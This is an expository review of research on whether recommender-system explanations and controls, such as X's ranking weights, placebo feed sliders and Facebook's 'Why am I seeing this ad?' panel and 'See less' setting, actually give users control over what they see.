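# Do Personalization Explanations Give Users Meaningful Control?

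## What personalization explanations and controls are, and how to test them

A personalization explanation tells a user why they saw a particular item, or how data about them shaped a result. One example is the panel that opens when a Facebook user clicks "Why am I seeing this ad?" Services usually pair explanations with user controls, which are settings, buttons or commands that people use to try to change what the service shows or does. Examples include a "Not interested" button, a list of muted words, and a switch to a chronological feed. Large platforms have offered both explanations and controls for about a decade, and European law now requires some of them. Researchers can test whether they give people real control over what they see, but it helps to know first how the software produces a feed.

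### From signals to a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks the posts, videos, products or ads that a person sees. X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its system than most platforms. According to X (2026), its "For You" feed starts by collecting candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from strangers that a similarity search matches to the user's past activity. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, and anything from accounts the user has blocked. A neural network then estimates how likely this user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. Most of the actions are welcome ones, such as liking, replying or lingering. Four are not: pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

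Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The company chooses the weights, and changing them can reorder posts even when the user has done nothing differently. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives some of the 2023 values: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If the model gives post A a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, and gives post B 0.5%, 5% and 30%, then A scores 0.33 and B about 0.27, so A goes first. In August 2026 X published weights that cut the reply value to 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, A drops to 0.16 and B to about 0.23, so B goes first. Such reversals are probably uncommon, since Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker, applied the new weights and found the order of posts almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.995). But platforms adjust their weights often, as the computer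 scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), so any explanation that mentions them can go out of date.

The probabilities come from patterns in behavior. Narayanan's longer primer, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), summarizes the method as looking at how similar users reacted to similar posts. Age, language and location help when someone first signs up, but they quickly become less important. A person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos watched or skipped.

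### Explicit and implicit signals

Most of that record consists of implicit signals, behavior from which the system infers a preference, such as watch time, clicks or a pause in scrolling. People give explicit signals to state a preference, for example by leaving a star rating, choosing a topic or pressing "not interested". Some signals are hard to classify. A like is deliberate, but Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues count it as engagement rather than a control in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), partly because other users can see it and people like things for social reasons.

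Implicit signals dominate because there are far more of them. Cunningham and colleagues reported on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, most of whom said that only a few percent of users use any ranking control other than the follow button. They also cite an internal Facebook analysis, which found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

But people also watch and reply to things they dislike. A Stanford-led team surveyed 715 X users about their values, then compared each person's "Following" feed with their "For You" feed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that matched them. Stated values don't cover everything a person wants from a feed, and Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, acknowledged that ranking by them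 could produce feeds that only echo personal taste. Even so, an explanation such as "You are interested in politics" can accurately reflect what someone clicks on while describing the person poorly.

### Why a short, honest explanation is hard to write

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the result. Giving one used to be fairly easy. Around 2010, Facebook ordered its feed with a hand-written formula that combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of post and its age. "You see this photo because you often interact with Maria and she posted it an hour ago" would have been a nearly complete explanation.

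Learned rankings don't come with reasons in plain words. Narayanan's primer for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains why, using the example of matrix factorization. From a table of who rated what, the algorithm works out the hidden attributes that best reproduce the ratings. One attribute may correspond roughly to "funny", but the algorithm represents it only as a number. Prediction doesn't require a name, so a person has to add the label "comedy" afterwards. Current systems are even harder to describe in plain words. Li and Gao count several thousand inputs to X's 2023 ranker, and X now says it has removed every hand-designed feature and lets the network learn relevance from the user's history.

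The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has concluded that a completely faithful explanation would simply be the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes this conclusion before arguing the other side. If Rudin is right, every short explanation leaves something out, and the dispute is over which omissions are tolerable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules about what it must disclose. Its test case is the notice that tells a person why a lender turned them down. The same reasoning applies to feeds. If the purpose is to let users change what they see, leaving out a minor factor they could alter may do more harm than leaving out a major one they can't.

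Fluent wording makes it harder for readers to tell a plausible reason from a true one. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that language models write convincing rationales for choices without identifying what caused those choices. One way to check an explanation is to use cases where the true reason is already known. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) does this with places that drive a recommendation. If the researchers know which places those are, a faithful explanation should name them.

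Outsiders rarely have such an answer key for a commercial platform, even when they have the code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. For example, the code contains a factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Its default is 0.75, but X may use a different value. When X released its newer system in January 2026, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann said in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a summary of expert reactions from the German media institute Leibniz-HBI, that preferences once visible in the code were now inside the trained model. X has since added a small pre-trained model and the ranking weights, but neither provides an explanation in words a user could read.

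A faithful explanation helps users change a result only if it is also actionable, meaning that it identifies something they can change to get a different result. "You saw this because you are 34 and live in Utrecht" may be true but leave the user with nothing to do. "Because you follow this page" suggests unfollowing the page, but that won't help if the page had little to do with the result.

### What explanations describe, and what people want from them

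Some explanations cover a single item, while others describe the whole system, such as a help page that lists the main ranking factors for everybody. A third kind describes the user by listing the interests the system has inferred, sometimes with a way to correct them. Facebook has combined these types. In *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads*, Thulasi, a product manager at the company, describes both the panel attached to one ad and an account-wide page of ad preferences. Researchers have gone further and let people edit the profile itself. In the experiment behind *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), one group of news readers could see and rewrite a description of how the system understood their preferences.

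An explanation or control at one level may not help at another. A user can read an accurate help page explaining that watch time counts heavily and still not know why a particular video appeared. Someone may also delete "running" from a list of interests and still see ads for running shoes because the advertiser uploaded that person's email address.

Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), list seven aims for explanations. Transparency means showing how the system works, and scrutability means letting users tell the system it is wrong. Trust is confidence in the system. Effectiveness is help in making good decisions, efficiency is help in making them quickly, and satisfaction is how pleasant the system is to use. Persuasiveness is how well the explanation gets someone to try or buy the item. They warn that these aims can conflict,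 so evaluators have to state which one they are measuring.

The warning matters because companies have their own reasons to like explanations. Netflix and Spotify found that giving a reason makes a recommendation more persuasive. One platform at the workshop reported that notes like "person X also clicked Y" raised engagement and retention. Regulators have hoped that explanations would give users information and choice. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to set out their main ranking parameters in plain language. A rise in clicks after a company adds explanations does not show whether users are better informed or have more choice.

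### The chain from explanation to control

For an explanation to give someone control, several steps must succeed in sequence. In an imaginary video app, 10,000 users keep getting diet videos they don't want. The shares below are invented, and each is a share of the people who completed the previous step.

| What has to happen | Share who get past | People left | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
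| The user notices the explanation | 40% | 4,000 | Platform logs, observation |
| The user understands it | 70% | 2,800 | Comprehension questions |
| The explanation is true | 80% | 2,240 | Tests with known causes |
| The user finds a control that matches | 60% | 1,344 | Usability tests |
| The user uses it | 50% | 672 | Platform logs |
| The system's output changes as asked | 70% | 470 | Audits, experiments |
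| The change lasts | 80% | 376 | Repeated audits |
| The result is one the user wanted | 80% | 301 | Experiments with surveys |

The average step here lets two thirds of people through, but only 3% end up with what they wanted because the shares multiply. Even if every step let 90% through, 43% would get what they wanted. The weakest step therefore offers the most room for improvement. Making every explanation true would raise the total from 301 to 376, while getting 80% of users to notice would double it.

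Researchers most often measure uptake, efficacy and persistence. Uptake is the share of users who use a control or open an explanation. Efficacy is how much the output changes when someone uses the control. Persistence is whether the choice stays in effect over time and across sessions.

There is evidence that users are lost at the early steps. In the news experiment above, the researchers hid instructions in ten articles telling participants which button to press, and 44 of the 146 paid participants got five or more wrong. Finding the right control is harder when a user only senses that something is wrong, and *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) argues that controls are useless to people who don't know which one to use. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document about hiding like counts. When users had to switch the feature on, 0.72% did. When Meta hid the counts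 by default, 35% left them hidden. Inertia explains much of that gap, so neither figure is a good measure of how many people wanted the feature. Design can also change uptake, and one platform used it to raise participation as much as tenfold.

The chain is a simplification. People press "not interested" without reading any explanation, and some skip the official controls. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed 40 users who had formed their own theories of how recommenders work and changed their behavior to steer them. An explanation may also be useful even when no control follows, if it persuades someone to leave the service.

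### Feeling in control and having control

Psychologists use the term perceived behavioral control for a person's belief that they have the means and opportunity to do something. Actual control over a feed requires that the person's choice change the output in the direction they intended. A person can have one without the other. Experiments with placebo settings have found that people can feel in charge of a setting that does nothing, and someone whose button worked may never notice that some videos stopped appearing.

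Surveys and interviews are the right way to learn whether users feel in control, but they can't establish whether users actually have control. Satisfaction scores are especially misleading because users tend to be happier with a system they can adjust, even when its recommendations get less accurate. Low scores are still informative. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which reviews earlier work before proposing controls in ordinary language, reports that people rarely use existing controls, that the controls often fail when they do, and that many users still feel they have little say.

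Researchers test whether a control works by auditing the system's output. In a sock-puppet audit, they run artificial accounts with scripted behavior and record what the accounts receive. Two accounts can watch the same videos while only one uses the control. The difference between their feeds is then a fairly clean estimate of the control's efficacy, and repeating the comparison weeks later tests persistence. But scripted accounts poorly represent people with years of history. Crowd-sourced audits collect data from real users instead, though they depend on whoever volunteers. Both methods can show how a system behaves without showing why. Reading the source code could help explain why, but Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one inspected source code, and that one didn't concern a recommender system.

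To find out whether a control changes what people see and do in ordinary life, researchers need a randomized experiment, in which chance decides who gets the feature. Comparing users of a control with non-users is unreliable because people who look for settings differ from those who don't. But when few people use a control, its average effect in a randomized experiment is small. If 3% of users press a button that halves their unwanted videos, the average for everyone offered it falls by only 1.5%, which a small study would miss. Researchers therefore need to measure uptake and efficacy separately to tell whether a null result means that the button doesn't work or that hardly anyone pressed it.

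## Laboratory experiments on explanations, settings and the feeling of control

Much of the concern about controls that only appear to work goes back to *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018), in which people browsed a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were. Sometimes the slider worked as labeled, and sometimes it put the posts in random order. People were more satisfied when the feed had a slider, whether or not it worked. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

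Interviews suggested why people didn't notice. When posts clashed with the setting, participants found reasons to think the slider had worked, and often blamed themselves for the mismatch. Using the settings on real platforms, by contrast, had little effect on satisfaction, and people often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want. The effect also didn't extend to every kind of control. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that letting people appeal content moderation decisions didn't make a platform seem any fairer or more trustworthy.

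### The slider, tested again

The 2018 experiment did not establish what had pleased people. A random order might show more varied posts, which would be a real improvement. Clicking might be satisfying in itself, or people might like having a setting even if they never use it. They might also think the feed is better because they expect it to be.

In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, designed a new experiment to separate these possibilities. They recruited 762 US adults from a panel that samples households at random, and had each person browse one of five randomly assigned versions of a Twitter feed for 60 seconds: a chronological feed with no setting, a shuffled feed with no setting, or a feed with a working popularity slider, a fake slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The shuffled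 feed should have scored well if variety was the cause, and the swap button should have scored well if clicking was.

Neither did. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two versions was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and the team estimated a 96% probability that the difference was below 0.45.

About three in ten people used the setting they had. Those who moved a slider reported feeling slightly more in control and, through that, slightly more satisfied, which fits the idea that the effect comes from expectations. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of a high control rating from 8% to 12%. The working slider did no better, multiplying the odds of a high rating by about 1.3 compared with 1.5 for the fake one, and the plausible range for each includes no effect. These comparisons are also weaker evidence than the main result because participants chose whether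 to use the slider.

The follow-up experiments make it unlikely that low use hid a bigger effect. They covered 123 Twitter users browsing their own feeds, and 64% of those who got the working slider used it. Satisfaction was the same as with no slider, and the most favorable estimate was a gain of 0.43 of a point. Even if slider users accounted for that entire gain, they would have gained about 0.67 of a point each, well below the original result.

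Hsu and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider was a way to see more posts. Their own feed scrolled endlessly, so people could find better posts without using a setting. If that's right, the original slider wasn't purely a placebo, because it gave people something useful even when its label was false.

Older research held that merely making a choice, such as picking a lottery ticket, makes people feel more likely to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) tested this in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. It found that choice rarely makes people feel more likely to get what they want unless it actually improves their chances.

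So the strong version of the 2018 claim, that a dummy setting makes people much happier, looks doubtful. A narrower version has held up, since people who used the fake slider felt at least as much in control as people who used the real one. But they browsed for only one minute, with a slider that changed the feed at once. Nobody in these experiments used a "see less like this" button, which changes a feed later and for an unknown period.

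### Explanations without content

Explanations can be placebos too. The idea comes from an experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask to jump the queue at a library copying machine. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request that gave no reason. Agreement rose to 94% when the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", and to 93% with the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

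Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a recommender in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, and ten got real ones, which described how the app used her details to work out calorie needs. The other ten got sentences such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

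The median answer to the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" on a five-point scale was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. More troubling, eight of the ten people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of the ten with real explanations. When the app recommended the salad at lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did.

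The groups were tiny, and every participant had an IT background. If explanations made no difference, a split of 0 to 4 between two groups of ten would turn up by chance about 9% of the time. Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive results and asked for larger studies. Their most useful suggestion was to compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the content mattered.

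The few experiments that have used empty or misleading explanations since then don't agree. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert compared real, placebo and no explanations among 37 adolescents using a mathematics platform. Explanations could raise initial trust when the researchers combined several components of it, such as competence and transparency, but not when they measured trust as a single thing. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and participants generally tended toward their own intuition.

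One difference is that people have opinions about songs, but users of the nutrition app had no way to check whether the salad would help, so they relied mostly on the wording. This is my best guess at why the results conflict, but the samples are too small to settle it.

Real explanations can also raise trust without giving users more control. De Croon, Segovia-Lizano and colleagues (2025), in *An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment*, found that clear explanations increased trust in a workplace food recommender even when its healthy suggestions went against people's preferences. That may be the goal of a health app, but it is different from helping people get what they asked for.

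### Control over release, and a feeling of control

Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein argued in a 2013 paper, *Misplaced Confidences*, that a control can work exactly as described and still leave people worse off. They called this the control paradox. In one experiment, they asked students personal questions for a profile on a new campus networking site. They told some students that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The second group faced a lower risk of exposure but revealed less, apparently because the random selection made them feel less in control of publication.

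The paradox depends on people paying attention to whether they decide to publish information, when much of the danger comes from who reads it and how they use it, which a publishing control doesn't affect. According to Hsu and colleagues' summary of the finding, people with more granular control over sharing chose to share more. If the extra disclosure outweighs the extra protection, a privacy setting raises the risk. The experiments measured willingness to disclose, not later harm, so they show how the paradox could arise but not how often it does.

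Something similar plausibly happens with personalization settings. Hsu and colleagues describe earlier research on a Facebook setting for ads that rely on partners' data. Some people wrongly believed that switching it off would also stop the company from tracking them. Users who believe this may well browse less carefully than they would if there were no setting.

The largest study of the feeling of control over ads shows how easily a company can produce that feeling. In *User Attitudes Towards Controls for Ad Interests Estimated On-device by the Browser*, Lachner, Cheng and Olsauskas-Warren surveyed 2,552 Chrome users in the United States and Britain in 2021. All three worked at Google, which was then planning to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. Under the plan, the browser would infer a few topics of interest from the sites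 a person visited and share those topics with websites.

Each respondent considered three scenarios: all cookies allowed, third-party cookies blocked, and the new scheme, illustrated by a settings page listing topics that the user could remove. After each one, they rated how well they could control personalized content. Ratings were higher for the topics page than for allowing all cookies, with an effect size of 0.34 in the United States and 0.36 in Britain (by convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium). The topics page had a smaller advantage over blocking third-party cookies, 0.18 in the United States and 0.12 in Britain. The median American rating was 3 out of 5 in all three scenarios.

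Participants saw pictures of settings, and none of them removed a topic and then checked whether the ads changed. They also all saw the scenarios in the same order, with Google's proposal last, which the researchers acknowledge may have primed them. I would find the comparison with blocking most telling if the design were stronger.

People felt more in control with the topics page than with blocking third-party cookies, even though blocking cookies shuts off one kind of tracking and the topics page leaves ad personalization running. Their feeling of control seems to depend more on seeing a list with a "remove" option than on what the setting stops.

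Before the survey, the team interviewed nine Chrome users, and some noticed a version of the control paradox on their own. When the interviewer suggested letting them add topics, several objected that this would give away more information. They also preferred "remove" to "like" and "dislike" buttons, because with the latter, one participant said, "you would not know what's happening after you do that."

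### What disclosure does to ads and to faith in the algorithm

Advertisers have a more direct interest in explanations, since a disclosure can change whether people buy. Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John studied this in a series of experiments summarized by Digital Content Next, a trade association of online publishers. They first found that people's acceptance of a use of data depended on whether the site had collected the data on its own pages or elsewhere on the web, and on whether people had stated the information themselves or the company had inferred it.

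In experiments that showed people ads with different disclosures, an ad did better when the disclosure said the data came from the same site than when it said the data came from other sites. Telling people that the company had inferred something about them raised privacy concerns and made the ad less effective. People who trusted a platform responded better to an ad that came with a disclosure. On a loyalty program's website, customers were more likely to click on products when the label said the recommendation was based on what they had shared.

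A company that cares about sales therefore has reason to disclose the practices people accept and keep quiet about the others. These experiments measured how well the ad worked, which is closer to persuasion than to control.

In *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising* (2018), Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues interviewed 32 Facebook users from the San Francisco area for up to three hours each, while the participants looked at their own ads. Only five had known that ad explanations existed, and none had ever seen the page where Facebook lists the interests it has inferred about them.

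At first, when an interest was wrong, 23 of the 32 participants looked for a reason why it might be right. One man decided that "Minneapolis" was on his list because he liked the musician Prince. But they kept finding errors. Facebook had assigned people interests such as "tears" and "Wednesdays", and one participant who used the travel app Kayak apparently ended up with an interest in kayaking. By the end, 26 had concluded that the algorithm was much less perceptive than they had thought. Eslami and colleagues call this algorithm disillusionment and consider it healthy, because it often eased people's fear of an all-knowing system.

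The participants also wrote their own explanations. One man aimed an imaginary ad at people like himself, using age, interest in music, income and the fact that he rented his home, but his explanation mentioned only age and interest in music. He knew the advertiser would have the other information but didn't want to hear it. Some people prefer an explanation that leaves out true causes, so it is risky to judge explanations by how much people like them.

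Eslami and colleagues didn't measure whether disillusioned users later behaved differently, but an earlier study gives a hint. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) showed Facebook users how the site's algorithm filtered their news feed and contacted them again two to six months later. Most were about as satisfied as before, but they used the site more actively and felt more in control of it. They may have learned to steer the feed, or may only have felt that they had.

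### Music recommenders that people could steer

Two experiments from 2012 give the best case for explanations. Both used music recommenders with controls that worked.

Todd Kulesza and colleagues, in *Tell me more?*, had 62 people personalize an internet radio station over several days. Some of them first got a lesson in how the recommender chose songs. The team tested everyone's understanding and found that people could quickly develop a sound understanding of the system's reasoning. Those whose understanding improved most were significantly more likely to get the station to play what they wanted. Knowing which features of a song the system responds to lets people give it useful corrections. Without that knowledge, someone may press "dislike" because of a song's singer and teach the system to avoid its tempo.

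Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues, in *Inspectability and control in social recommenders*, tested 267 people online with a system that suggested music based on the tastes of their Facebook friends. Some participants saw a graph tracing each suggestion back through particular friends to music the participant liked, while others saw only a list. Independently of this, some could adjust the weight given to their friends or to the music they had listed, while others could adjust nothing. Both the graph and the controls made people feel that they understood the system and could direct it, and both led them to rate the recommendations more highly.

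Both experiments have weaknesses. In Kulesza's, the participants who learned most may also have been the most motivated, and motivated users might have tuned the station better anyway. Knijnenburg's relied mainly on ratings and had no fake control for comparison, so part of the gain could be the placebo effect that Vaccaro and colleagues reported. The 2025 results make this less likely, since a fake slider barely changed satisfaction, but they don't rule it out for a different system and a longer task.

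These experiments differed in three ways from the ones with sliders, nutrition apps and ad settings. First, the explanation showed a cause that the user could change. A listener who saw that a bad suggestion came through one friend could reduce that friend's influence, whereas the people in Eiband's study learned about calorie formulas they couldn't adjust. Second, people had their own goal and could judge the result, because they know whether they like a song. Third, the music systems responded to their users, which the mock-up of the topics page could not do.

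Newer work supports the idea that people need to be able to check what a control does. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, built a set of feed controls for the social network Bluesky and had ten people compare them. The participants' experience depended more on whether they could verify what a control had done, and fix it if it went wrong, than on the type of control. A study of ten people is only a pilot, but the finding matches what the Chrome users said about "like" buttons. Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues, in *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*, had the same concern and studied how quickly a system should respond to feedback so that people can judge the effects of what they press.

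Commercial platforms seldom document what their settings do or give people an easy way to confirm that they worked, as Hsu and colleagues point out. A Facebook user who reads why an ad appeared can't inspect the auction that placed it, so outside researchers have had to buy ads targeted at themselves and compare the explanations with the actual targeting.

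## Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" and its "See less" setting

Facebook's ad explanations are easier to test than most, because anyone can place an ad there. Testing the settings takes more work, since researchers have to recruit real users and count their ads for weeks.

### What Facebook promised

Users open the "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel from the menu in the corner of an ad. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, date it to 2014. The early panel usually gave one characteristic that the advertiser had picked, such as an interest in electronic music. Another sentence, beginning "There may be other reasons", added an age range and a place. A separate page, Ad Preferences, listed the interests and other traits that Facebook had inferred about the user.

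In July 2019 Thulasi wrote that the panel had so far highlighted "one or two of the most relevant reasons" and would now show more of the advertiser's targeting, including the interests that had matched the user with the ad and the website or page the information came from. Users could also look up which businesses had uploaded a list with the user's email address or phone number and used it for an ad in the past seven days.

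In February 2023, Meta, Facebook's parent company, began to describe its own role in choosing which ads a user sees. Pavón (2023), in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, announced that the panel would list topics summarizing the user's activity on and off Meta's services, such as liking a friend's post or using a sports website. This activity "may inform" the machine-learning models that deliver ads. Instagram got the new version in stages, ending with its Reels videos in April 2025.

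The hedge in "may inform" reflects how hard it is to explain why someone sees an ad. *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers had to explain ad models that use extremely complex inputs, connect people's activity to ads in unintuitive ways, and feed into one another. The panel also has only a second or two to produce its explanation. According to Castleman and Korolova, the topics come from models similar to the ones that deliver the ads, so at best they approximate the real reasons.

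The "See less" setting dates from 2021. A user searches the ad topics in Ad Preferences for one such as "Parenting" and presses "See less". Facebook promised on its help page that "you won't get as many ads about that topic" and that advertisers could no longer target the user through an interest in it. It also warned that some related ads might still appear. The promise about advertisers covers only targeting by interest, and ads on the topic can reach a user by other routes.

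### Buying ads to check the explanations

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri et al., 2018) divides the path of an ad into three stages: Facebook infers traits about its users, advertisers choose the traits they want, and an auction picks among the ads competing for each user. Ad Preferences covered the inference and the panel covered the advertiser's choice, but neither covered the auction. Even a perfect panel would have explained why a user was eligible for an ad, but not why that ad appeared instead of another.

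The team recruited 35 people, mainly co-workers and relatives, whose browsers recorded 26,173 ads along with their explanations. The researchers then bought 135 ad campaigns aimed at these people, recommending a vacation in Saarbrücken or Nice. They usually bid about three times the price Facebook suggested so that the ads would be shown, and 96 campaigns reached at least one participant. Because the researchers had set the targeting, they knew what a correct explanation would contain.

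In 79 campaigns that required people to match two or three attributes, every explanation the team collected showed only one. When the attributes were of the same type, it was always the most common one. For example, an ad for people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) came with an explanation that mentioned only video games, though the rarer interest would have been more informative. When the types differed, Facebook chose which to show in a fixed order: demographic traits, interests, uploaded contact lists, then behavior. Earlier research had found that people often consider behavioral attributes more sensitive than demographic ones, so this order tended to hide what users would most want to know.

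So in these campaigns, the "most relevant reasons" that Thulasi later described were often just the ones that applied to the most people. A dishonest advertiser targeting people by a sensitive interest could try to hide it by adding a second condition that nearly everyone meets, such as using Facebook on a mobile device (2 billion people), because the panel would probably show only that condition.

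Some explanations were misleading as well as incomplete. In 65 campaigns the team chose no location at all, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people in a particular place, which turned out to be wherever the user was at the time. Only the words "may be" kept this from being false. The panel also left out:

- the actual trait, when it came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made targeting attributes in the United States, including income and net worth, but users saw only the broker's name.
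- the detail an advertiser had used to find someone on a contact list, such as an email address or a phone number.
- any group the advertiser had excluded.

The Ad Preferences page was also incomplete. It listed 153 inferred attributes for the median user and gave reasons for interests, such as having liked a related page or clicked on a related ad. In 97% of cases the reason didn't identify the page, ad or action, so a user who wanted to remove an interest couldn't tell which like to undo. The page showed no data from data brokers, and a Facebook representative had defended this omission by saying that the company hadn't collected that data.

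Andreou and colleagues' 35 participants came from the researchers' own circles and are a poor sample of Facebook users. Still, one clear example is enough to show that explanations can leave out true reasons, and the researchers had dozens. The sample can't show how often ordinary users met a misleading explanation, and the ranking of attribute types is based on only a handful of campaigns for some combinations. The 2019 update also dealt directly with the worst fault, the limit of one attribute.

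Twitter introduced similar explanations soon after Facebook. In *What Twitter Knows* (2020), Miranda Wei and colleagues tested fuller versions, and participants preferred the more detailed ones, according to Lee, Logas and colleagues in *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations*. That preference doesn't quite fit with the man in Eslami's interviews who left his income out of the explanation he wrote for himself. People may like detail in general and still not want to read certain facts about themselves.

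### Pressing "See less" and counting the ads

Castleman and Korolova chose two topics on which unwanted ads can do harm, parenting and weight control. Women have complained for years that they couldn't get rid of ads about pregnancy and children's health, which forced some of them to relive a trauma. Diet ads can worsen anxiety in people with a history of disordered eating. In early 2024 the researchers recruited 201 Facebook users, but did not specifically seek people with such histories. The parenting group had 110 people with a child under ten, and the weight-control group had 91 people who had dieted and exercised.

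Each participant shared eight ads from their feed in the first round and seven in each of two later rounds, about a week apart. At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a random half of each group to mark "See less" for their topic. They scored every ad as 1 if it was directly about the topic, 0.5 if somewhat related and 0 if unrelated, then averaged the scores. The last column below is the change from the first round to the third, in percentage points.

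| Group | Before | Right after | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, no action | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% | +6.1 |
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% | −2.4 |
| Weight control, no action | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% | +13.2 |
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% | +7.6 |

In both topics, people who pressed "See less" ended with a lower share of related ads than people who did nothing. Relative to the change in the control group, their share was 8.5 percentage points lower for parenting and 5.6 points lower for weight control. Neither difference was statistically significant, even at the study's lenient 10% threshold. If the button did nothing, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 23% of the time for parenting (p = 0.229) and 13% for weight control (p = 0.129).

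Castleman and Korolova call the control ineffective, but their results are too uncertain to support that claim. Each person saw seven ads per round, so one extra diaper ad raises a person's share of parenting ads by 14 points, and the averages are very noisy. The researchers' test compared ranks rather than averages, but as a rough guide, if the parenting result's p-value of 0.229 had come from an ordinary comparison of averages, it would imply a plausible range from about 22 points fewer parenting ads to about 5 points more. Parenting ads would have made up about 22% of the "See less" group's ads if the group had followed the control group's trend. The data are therefore consistent with the button removing nearly every parenting ad or none.

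The two topics also involved different people, so their results can be combined. A standard method gives a combined p-value of about 0.05, assuming that both tests were two-sided and that the ranks moved in the same direction as the averages. This is modest evidence that the button has some effect.

The study shows that "See less" does not block a topic. A week after using it, people were still seeing related ads at a rate of about one in seven for parenting and one in nine for weight control. The setting therefore fails people who find these ads painful, whether or not its effect was statistically significant.

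The results are also harder to interpret because only 46 people in the parenting group and 28 in the weight-control group marked "See less". The second figure is well short of half of 91, and random assignment keeps a comparison fair only when people do what the researchers ask.

The other is that most participants had seen no ads on their topic in the first round, 62 of the 110 in the parenting group and 79 of the 91 in the weight-control group. The researchers asked them to visit the websites of advertisers such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta through tracking code, and asked them again in the last round. These visits probably explain why weight-control ads rose so steeply even among people who had pressed the button. Facebook had promised to stop advertisers from targeting people by their interest in the topic, but advertisers can also target people who recently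 visited their sites. The test was harsh but not unrealistic, since people who want to see fewer diet ads do sometimes visit a gym's website.

Castleman and Korolova also suspected that the button would work less well for people whom Facebook's system identifies as likely customers. Among the parents who used it, the share of related ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else (p = 0.085 after adjusting for the number of tests). In the weight-control group, likely customers and others did not differ significantly. With one positive result out of two, from a few dozen people, this remains a hypothesis. It is worth testing in a bigger study because a woman who has lost a pregnancy may have data that looks much like a new mother's.

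The researchers also collected the explanation attached to each of the 3,868 ads. They looked closely at local ads, such as those for health services or events in a particular town, because an honest explanation should normally mention the place or something the user had done. For 67% of the local ads, the explanation gave only generic information, such as the user being 18 or older and living in the United States. Another 17% mentioned an interest, and 16% mentioned some activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website.

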